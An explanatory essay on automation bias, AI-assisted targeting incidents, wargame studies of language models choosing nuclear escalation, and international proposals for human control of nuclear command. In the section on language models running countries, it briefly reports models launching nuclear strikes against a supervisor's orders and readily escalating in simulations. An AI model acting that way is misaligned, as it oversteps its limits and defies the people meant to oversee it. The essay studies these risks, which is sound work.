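Anyone who wants an officer to check a warning system is counting on the officer to notice when it is wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of checking since the 1990s, mostly with students, pilots and members of the public. People can fail at it through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily, which might lead an officer to endorse a false alarm. They can also fail through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. An officer might then dismiss a real attack.

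### Early work on time-critical aids

Cummings wrote about automation bias long before her Chatham House paper. In a 2004 paper on decision aids for urgent tasks, she argued that people tend to stop looking for contrary information once a computer offers a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse.

Some of the evidence came from a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students performed a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and told them when to act. The computer was usually right, but it missed some events and gave some bad advice. When it missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time. Students without it responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events. When the computer recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though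 instruments they knew to be reliable showed the correct readings. The exact figures may not apply to a warning centre, because students in a laboratory have little at stake, but the experiment shows that people can overlook good evidence on their own screens.

In *Effects of Time Pressure*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, including Cummings, designed a task closer to war. A missile strike planner had to match missiles to missions, and the deadlines changed towards the end. The researchers expected people under time pressure to rely more on automation to cope with the extra work. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) considered that effect too well established to need testing again.

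### Seven seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn instead studied whether people's knowledge of AI matters. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more in which the aircraft was partly or wholly obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of those ten rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

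| Participants | Answers changed after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Least background in AI | 20% |
| Some background (the peak) | 25% |
| Most background in AI | 16% |
| No practice rounds correct | Over 25% |
| All five practice rounds correct | 18% |

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow its advice, which Horowitz and Kahn compare to the overconfidence of beginners in other fields. Participants followed a human more often than an AI when the adviser had "extensive testing and training", but preferred the AI when the adviser was still learning.

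The differences are modest, and changing an answer is not always a mistake. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is practically guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system. But the overall figure of 23 per cent probably understates how often people gave way when the adviser disagreed with them, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with their first answer and they had little reason to change it.

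### Cadets and soldiers

Two studies published in 2026 tested people with military training. One, *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on automation bias and algorithm aversion. The cadets did better than the public. According to Defense One (2026), they scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to trust it when it was wrong. There were reasons to expect the opposite, since officers face pressure to decide quickly and may not understand the technical risks of AI. West Point had made AI a special focus of that academic year, so the result may reflect the teaching, the kind of person who becomes a cadet, or both.

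*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (2026), the two experiments found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced this aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

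This is the best evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the screen shows. Officers would not necessarily be warier still in a nuclear alert, even though the collateral damage could be far greater. An officer who rejects a recommended air strike is usually making the cautious choice. In a missile warning centre the cautious choice is less obvious, because if the officer dismisses a real alarm, their own country could lose its missiles.

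It is also unclear whether practice makes people better at checking. Horowitz (2026) expects knowledge and experience of AI to make automation bias less likely over time, though he thinks nuclear stability depends more on whether states trust their forces to survive a first strike. According to another Defense One (2026) article, researchers at the Wharton business school found almost the opposite among chatbot users, who spent less and less time checking the answers and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Both could be right, since studying how a system fails may help people find its errors, while daily use alone may lead them to stop checking.

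### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew also saw what looked like a missile coming towards them. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed.

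British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The battery had no working link to its headquarters, so the crew could not ask whether friendly aircraft were nearby. They had completed full training, but it concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. They fired and killed both airmen.

Ten days later another battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre, the crew received an order to ready the launchers but did not intend to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

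Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, treats the shootdowns as a failure of the whole system, including its design and the conditions its operators worked under. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and operators had about ten seconds to veto a complex system's decision. Horowitz and Kahn likewise describe a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier because the organisation used the automated settings by default.

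Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the Army's approach to Patriot with the Navy's approach to Aegis, the air defence system on its warships. The Navy traditionally gave its crews more control, but this did not prevent every error. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes believed that an Iranian airliner was diving towards them, although the ship's system had correctly recorded it climbing. They shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Rechecking the system's data would have helped the Vincennes crew, whereas saving the Tornado required someone with information that was not on the Patriot's screen.

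### Lavender

Israel reportedly used software called Lavender to pick out suspected Hamas members in Gaza. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a +972 Magazine report that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

One of the magazine's sources described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male. That check would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name. At that pace, one person would check 180 targets an hour. If 10 per cent of them were wrong, that person would see 18 errors an hour and would probably approve most of them.

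The Israeli military disputes this account. It has denied using AI to identify militants and says that its analysts must examine each target independently. If the magazine's sources are right, their account contrasts sharply with *Black Box Warfare*, which also concerns Israeli personnel and AI targeting aids. Working conditions may explain the difference, since people in an experiment have no daily quota and nobody criticises them for being slow. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that, in AI-assisted targeting generally, doctrine, command climate and how armed forces evaluate their staff determine whether people use their judgement.

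### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that this was false. They relied on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

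According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes the CNN report at length, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst accepted that conclusion and used AI again to turn it into a standard intelligence report.

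Commanders therefore saw a document that The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes as "formatted like any other". They had at least as long to check it as it takes to launch aircraft and prepare a boarding team. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and called off the boarding. One of CNN's sources said the mistake had "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious provocation, but it is unclear whether China would have responded with force.

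Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst better than the commanders, who thought they were trusting a colleague's work. One person failed to check a chatbot's answer, which then became an official document, and nothing in its appearance gave later readers a reason to take special care. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't pass on how uncertain their sources are. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

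A person eventually stopped the error, which supporters of human control can fairly cite, but only after aircraft were flying. CNN's sources said that similar mistakes had happened before and that the armed forces have no standard joint rules for catching AI errors in targeting.

Nobody caught the mistake in the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Agahi. Investigators found that an intelligence analyst had written a note about the site, but others missed it, and the military's computer systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst had the right information, but it did not reach the people who approved the target. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*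 (2026) reports that three Democratic senators have asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to give their inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate this strike and another incident.

### How much one alarm is worth

Even a perfectly attentive officer would find it hard to judge whether a nuclear alert is real, because real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning system averages one false alarm a decade and detects 99.9 per cent of attacks, and that the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 each year.

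If these conditions held for 100,000 years, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect practically all of them. It would also raise 10,000 false alarms. Only about 100 of the roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so the chance that an alarm was real would be about 1 per cent. It is easy to confuse this chance with the 99.9 per cent, which is the share of attacks that the system detects.

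The statistical case for dual phenomenology rests on the effect of adding a second sensor. If that sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly confirms only 1 false alarm in 1,000, it would confirm 99 of the attacks and 10 of the false alarms. An alarm that both sensors reported would then be real 99 times out of 109, or about 91 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that one AI interprets the data from both, and that when it mistakes a harmless event for a missile in the satellite data, it repeats the mistake in the radar data half the time. It would confirm about 5,000 of the false alarms, and only about 2 per cent of "confirmed" attacks would be real. The screen might still show two sensors in agreement, as before.

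The table adds one case in which the AI repeats its error only once in a hundred times, and two cases in which an officer checks the first sensor's alarms without a second sensor. The officer is assumed to accept 95 per cent of real attacks as genuine.

| Who or what checks the first alarm | Real attacks that pass | False alarms that pass | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
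| Independent second sensor | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| Same AI, repeats its error half the time | 99 | 5,005 | 2% |
| Same AI, repeats its error 1 time in 100 | 99 | 110 | 47% |
| Officer who rejects 90% of false alarms | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Officer who rejects 99% of false alarms | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Even a small overlap in errors makes confirmations much less reliable. If the AI repeats one mistake in a hundred, about half of the confirmed attacks are false. The officer who rejects 99 per cent of false alarms does much better than any group in the experiments, but is still less useful than the independent sensor and misses more real attacks.

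The results also depend on the chance of an attack, which nobody knows and which rises in a crisis. If that chance were 1 in 10 a year instead of 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the first sensor alone would be real about half the time. Advice to treat every alarm as almost certainly false, though good in a quiet year, would therefore be dangerous in a very tense one. False alarms might also become more common in a crisis, because states are more likely to move forces and hold exercises.

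### What training, time and independent evidence can repair

The cadets' results suggest that training helps people judge when to trust a machine, and the Tornado case shows what can happen when a crew has practised for threats but not for false alarms. Experience on the job can't replace training. If there were one false alarm a decade, an officer who served for three years on one of five rotating crews would have about a 6 per cent chance of being on duty for it. Officers would have to learn from simulated errors, and a simulation contains only the errors its designers thought of. Simulations also have to be kept separate from the live system, since a training tape caused the American false alarm of 1979.

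Training cannot help readers catch an AI error when nothing they see reveals it. Even if the commanders who read about the Chinese ship had taken a course on automation bias, they would still have seen an ordinary report by an analyst. A rule requiring any document that relies on AI to say so and list the underlying sources would have helped more, because readers would have known what to check.

More time would have given the Patriot crew a chance to check whether the "missile" behaved like one. But the students in the 1999 experiment could already see the correct readings, and several people passed on the report about the ship before anyone examined it closely. Extra time helps when someone is responsible for looking for contrary evidence and has access to the original data. Otherwise, people may use the time to prepare to act on the error, as the commanders did with the ship.

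Independent evidence can help people the most in catching a machine's errors, because it can expose errors that look entirely convincing to the operator. Stanislav Petrov lacked such evidence in 1983, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported a US missile launch. But a second sensor is not enough if the same program interprets the data from both. Ideally, whoever interprets the second source should not know what the first one showed.

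Radar confirmation of an attack also takes time to arrive. In Blair's timeline, a president who orders a launch before then is relying on one kind of sensor, as in the first row of the table.

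## Can AI judge well in a nuclear crisis?

Independent sensors can expose a false alarm, but someone still has to judge what an ambiguous warning means and how an adversary will react. Cummings argued in 2017 that people should make these judgements because machines fail where uncertainty is high. This argument was partly about the machines of the time, and newer ones handle some kinds of uncertainty much better.

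### A test of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Its designers meant it to be easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning and memory among the abilities it requires. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human, so a model that succeeds only after many unnecessary actions scores poorly.

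When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, 2026). In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent on that setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

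According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans, partly in a compact notation of its own, and built tools to help itself. This is close to what Cummings called knowledge-based reasoning, which machines can now do.

The uncertainty in a nuclear alert differs from that in these games because a player can try a move, see what happens and adjust, while a president cannot launch to find out whether an alarm is real. The games also have fixed rules and a definite goal, whereas an adversary in a crisis may be lying, frightened or undecided.

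### Language models in charge of countries

To study behaviour closer to a crisis, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run imaginary countries in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each led a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. For the four models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, nuclear actions made up between 0 and 0.21 per cent of all actions. GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training, once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it", and nuclear actions made up about 7 per cent of its total.

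Nuclear actions made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, an average of 1.2 per simulation, because the model took several hundred actions each time. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

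Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games, totalling 329 turns, across seven scenarios. These included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a fear that the other side was about to strike first. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's move and announced an intention. Each then chose, without seeing the rival's choice, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

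At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one of the games (95 per cent). All-out nuclear war happened three times. Only Gemini chose it, in one game. In the other two, random accidents built into the game turned lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2 into all-out attacks. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have made it seem far more restrained than it was under a deadline.

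Leo Keay thinks abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, he describes more specific simulations, including a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030 and a 2035 conflict that also involves Russia. Keay gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, made it weigh escalation against restraint, and repeated the process hundreds of times.

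Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, well before their state was in danger of collapse. Their use was usually limited and rarely brought a decisive victory. Keay reached a similar conclusion about the threshold for nuclear use from exercises with human players. That agreement is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation, because the material given to the model included lessons from wargames.

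### How much the game decides

Payne's scenarios and rules gave the models reasons to escalate. In the first-strike scenario, both sides were briefed that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Under the scoring, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less unless either side had already used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numbers assigned to the options, but they saw the results of each turn.

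The rules do not fully explain the results, because the three models behaved differently under them. The only game without nuclear use was between two copies of GPT-5.2, which avoided it for 40 turns.

Other games also suggest that the rules strongly affect how models behave. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), telling players when the game would end raised the rate of war to 100 per cent for all four models, including one that was otherwise strongly cooperative. In the strategy game in *Age of LLM* (2026), all 18 matches under the early rules ended in a nuclear victory. After the designers changed rules that had made conventional conquest harder, the share fell to 28 of 36. A president facing incoming missiles also has a deadline but, unlike a player, has to consider what happens after it.

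*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether language affects models' advice on nuclear strikes. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, so launching always won at no risk. Five of them launched in most runs whatever the language. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese, although the military situation was identical. In that same situation, adding an instruction to the English prompt to write all analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 per cent.

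Touchent presented the task as a board game because some models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A model's move in such a game may therefore be a poor guide to what it would recommend if it treated the weapons as real.

The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used real countries. This project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI collected about 380,000 answers from eight models across 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. They chose nuclear use or threats 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference isn't necessarily bias, since the two countries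 have different nuclear doctrines.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The test resembles the "noise audit" that Unal and colleagues suggested for officers. Nobody has put the same questions to officers, so it is unclear whether they would be more consistent.

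| Study | Models | Amount of testing | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 150 simulations | 0–0.21% of actions, about 7% for GPT-4-Base |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | 95% of games |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs per condition | 0–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | 5 answers per question | Under 2% of answers on escalation |

The last column mixes different units. Payne's two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of resulting in nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. A low rate per answer can therefore mean a high rate per crisis, though a 2 per cent rate would not by itself explain the 95 per cent figure.

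In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson describe their own game between two AI-run nuclear states with a border dispute and argue that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. The cause might be the models' training data, the briefing or the scoring, and researchers would have to vary each separately to find out.

The models in these studies are also out of date, and none of the studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November 2026. There is a little evidence that somewhat older models remain sensitive to details. In an informal blog test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to launch a strike that would save 1,000 of its own civilians but kill 1,000 of the enemy's. It struck in 10 of 12 runs when acting for the United States against China, but never when the roles were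 reversed. A dozen runs by one blogger are weak evidence, and a larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not show the general pattern.

### Experts in the same game

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) offers the most direct comparison between AI and people. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same wargame to 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. In the game, an American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and then an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The options did not include nuclear weapons.

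GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models matched the experts less closely. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon pick targets.

The models were poor at imitating a group of people. They played much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, and Lamparth and colleagues say the simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony". Simulated advisers who always agree would be no substitute for a real adviser, who might object to a plan.

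Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best choice, so how closely a model matched the experts doesn't show how well it judged. A model that differed from them may have judged better, worse or just differently.

### No answers to mark against

There have been too few nuclear crises to show whether AI can judge well in one. Every alarm so far has been false, so a program that always answered "false alarm" would have a perfect record but be useless in a real attack. Language models' training data also probably includes accounts of Stanislav Petrov and the Cuban missile crisis, so a correct answer about these cases may show only that the model can recall the outcome.

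Testers would need about 3,000 independent cases without an error to be 95 per cent confident that a system makes the wrong call less than once in 1,000 crises. They could easily simulate that many crises, but somebody would have to decide the right answer in each, and a model that made the same mistakes as that person could still score well.

In some simulations, software also decides what happens. In the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 described the consequences of each day's actions, and all the countries responded to its description. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns about this problem and argues that no wargame that relies on language models should inform policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that it is safe for that purpose. Matlin would use such games to find a model's failures. This is sensible because a reckless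 launch in a game is a reason for concern, but even a hundred peaceful games are weak evidence that a model would judge well in a real crisis.

Testers can score some parts of the task, such as predicting a rival's moves. Payne compared each model's forecasts with what its rival then did, and found that Claude's were close 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. In two games Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats and predicted that it would stop short of a nuclear attack, just before GPT-5.2 launched one. These were all forecasts about other language models, though, and a model that makes them well may still fail to predict what a general in Beijing or Moscow will do.

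The lack of data is just as much a problem for the claim that people judge better, because no president has a tested record in nuclear crises either. The evidence does not show whether people or AI would judge better. Cummings's premise was a reasonable description of the technology in 2017, but it is now an open question.

### If the machine judged better

Competence is the ability to read a situation correctly and foresee the consequences of each response, while authority is the right to decide. The table shows what would remain of the main arguments for human control if a machine had proved more competent than any leader.

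| Argument for human control | If a machine judged better |
|---|---|
| Machines fail when the facts are unclear | Fails |
| People catch errors that machines miss | Survives if their errors differ |
| Someone must decide which risks are worth taking | Survives |
| Someone must answer for the decision | Survives, but is weak where leaders answer to nobody |
| Officers can refuse a reckless order | Survives, because it restrains the leader |
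| An enemy or supplier could tamper with the machine | Survives unless security improves too |

The second argument holds even if the person is clearly the worse judge. Suppose a machine mistakes 1 per cent of false alarms for attacks and recognises 99 per cent of real attacks, while an officer mistakes 10 per cent and recognises 90 per cent. If both must agree before a launch and their errors are independent, they would together accept 0.1 per cent of false alarms, compared with 1 per cent for the machine alone. But they would also miss about 11 per cent of real attacks, compared with 1 per cent for the machine alone. A country with submarines that can retaliate later could accept that, but one that relies on missiles in silos might not.

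Touchent's experiment illustrates the third argument. Claude Sonnet's reasoning in English was that launching removed all remaining risk. In Japanese, its reasoning was that victory was already certain, so there was no reason to accept the "moral cost". Both answers relied on the same military facts but differed in how much the lives of the other side's people should count. Better forecasting would not settle that difference. Somebody has to choose the values, either during the crisis or years earlier when engineers build the system.

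In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) worry mainly about responsibility. They argue that language models only imitate judgement, and that leaders who mistake the imitation for the real thing may hand over decisions and feel that they are no longer to blame. The claim about imitation has become a less useful guide to performance, since a model that can solve unfamiliar games does so whether or not it understands them as a person would. Their worry about blame does not depend on that claim, because software cannot be voted out like a president or tried in court like a general.

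This argument is limited because there might be no election or trial after a nuclear war, and some nuclear-armed states have no free elections anyway. Accountability would have to work mainly in advance, by making leaders think about what they would have to defend.

People can keep authority over nuclear decisions and still heed a system with better judgement. If a system had somehow proved very good at recognising false alarms and flagged an alarm as possibly false, a president who dismissed this without a reason would be using that authority badly. Keay wants AI to help leaders explore how a crisis might develop while people remain responsible for the decision. Scale AI, which sells AI to the US military, also writes in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

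The harder case is a government that knowingly delegates. An elected parliament could decide after open debate to let a machine block a launch, or even order one. People would have used their authority to make that decision, so an argument from authority alone does not rule it out. If the machine wrongly blocked a launch, it could delay or prevent retaliation, though officials might still be able to override it. But if it wrongly ordered one, the missiles would already be gone by the time parliament could revoke its power.

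## Can human control be specified and checked between states?

Even if a government decided how much a machine may do, it would still have to convince its rivals, who cannot see the machine. A promise of human control reassures them only if they know what it covers and can check whether the government is keeping it. The nuclear-armed states have not yet agreed on what such a promise should cover or how to check it.

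Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. His *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026) distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority over the forces, from NC3, the hardware and software that make it possible. Biden and Xi's promise concerned only the exercise of authority.

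### What the United Nations asked for

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to cover the hardware and software too, in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Klare describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed the text, according to CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026).

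In a non-binding resolution, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put such control into practice and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate" decisions on nuclear use.

| Vote | All states | Nuclear-armed states |
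|---|---|---|
| For | 118 | None |
| Against | 9 | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Abstained | 44 | China, India, Pakistan |

According to the United Nations record, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic cast the other three votes against the resolution. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, found it unsurprising that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. Their paper for RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, lists the three abstentions.

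Still, the result is odd, because France, Britain and the United States had made a broad promise of human control in 2022. They may have found the resolution's opening words harder to accept, since these call the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. They may also have disliked letting the Assembly make demands about their command systems.

The American delegation did explain its opposition to a separate resolution on military AI, which it feared would lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". Klare sees the vote on nuclear command as consistent with that outlook. If he is right, the United States objected to international rules on AI in general, and a better definition of human control would not have changed its vote.

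Diplomacy in 2026 produced little more. The Assembly's resolution 80/58 led to informal exchanges on military AI, which Kimball called inconclusive in July. The NPT conference in May failed to agree on an outcome for the third time in a row, although its chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. It therefore produced no joint commitment on AI, only the separate national reports in which the United States and Russia affirmed a human role.

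The REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, the same year. Kimball credits the summits with important work but says they lack American, Russian and Chinese support. Their agenda also ranges from AI safety to autonomous weapons, which leaves limited room for nuclear operations. The United States had endorsed the 2024 summit's Blueprint, which included a line on nuclear decisions, so American support seems to have weakened. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, attributes the UN resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. These problems also affected the other meetings.

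### Giving somebody a job to do

In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* argued that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The association's magazine, Arms Control Today, published it alongside a feature on mitigating the risks of AI in nuclear operations, the subject of Shanahan's September talk. The association is also working with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and a European partner on a set of specific options, according to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*.

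The table sets out the main proposals. The last column is the most important for a rival, and several proposals do badly there.

| Proposal | Who acts | What it could prevent | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the uses of AI that each side finds destabilising | Governments, together | Steps that alarm a rival unintentionally | The statements |
| Set testing standards | Regulators and contractors | Installing poorly tested software | The standard, but probably not the results |
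| Separate warning software from launch systems | Engineers and commanders | A false alarm that launches missiles directly | Almost nothing |
| Review the whole nuclear system | Independent experts | Accidental or unauthorised use | That a review took place |
| Flag possible bias during a crisis | Advisers, using software | Decisions based on unexamined assumptions | Almost nothing |
| Ban autonomous nuclear weapon systems | Governments | A strike that nobody ordered | Some vehicles and tests |
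| Set up a hotline for AI incidents | Leaders and officers | Mistaking a malfunction for an attack | The calls |
| Agree on conduct at sea | Ship and aircraft crews | Dangerous encounters | The conduct itself |

Su and colleagues propose that nuclear-armed states first name the features of AI systems that they find destabilising. Officials would then work out how each feature could cause problems in different parts of nuclear command, and how to limit them. China, for example, might name software like the AI that Australia, Britain and the United States used in a 2023 test to track Chinese submarines from sonar data. If China thought its submarines were no longer safe, it might put other forces on higher alert.

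But a government that says which risks worry it also reveals its weaknesses. If China told the United States that it was worried about AI sonar, for example, that might encourage the Americans to build more. Su and colleagues suggest a UN study that asks states what they see as the main risks, which would at least let each government decide how much to reveal.

Standards would be easier to discuss. Su and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for riskier systems, as in the European Union's AI Act, and expect each country to do much of the work internally and with its contractors. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from a University of Pennsylvania research centre, points out that some testing practices are public because the technology has commercial origins. Diplomats could refer to these practices without exposing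 a secret programme. This should work for general qualities such as resistance to tampering, but there is no public test of whether software recognises a nuclear attack.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, large technology companies committed to what observers called a kill switch for AI that poses intolerable risks. Su and colleagues think a similar shutdown mechanism could serve as a fail-safe in nuclear systems. Officers would need a backup they had practised with, though, because switching off the warning software in a crisis could otherwise leave them without warning of an attack.

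Kimball wants "firebreaks" that stop any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. One would physically disconnect AI used in early warning from launch authority, much as Sethi recommends. He would also forbid AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or revising them during a conflict. This ban goes further than any of the governments' pledges, which would allow software to propose a target as long as people kept control of the decision.

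### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of how well a country's nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Su and colleagues date the most recent American review to 2022. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for reviews that cover AI in every country with nuclear weapons.

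Its author, Isabelle Williams, argues that AI undermines assumptions that may have guided earlier reviews. Reviewers could assume that a system would behave largely as intended, that testers could validate it adequately, and that human judgement was central to each decision. They could also examine a piece of hardware more or less by itself, whereas AI interacts across many systems. Williams adds that the people who build frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expert, and a government would have to let some of them see its most secret systems.

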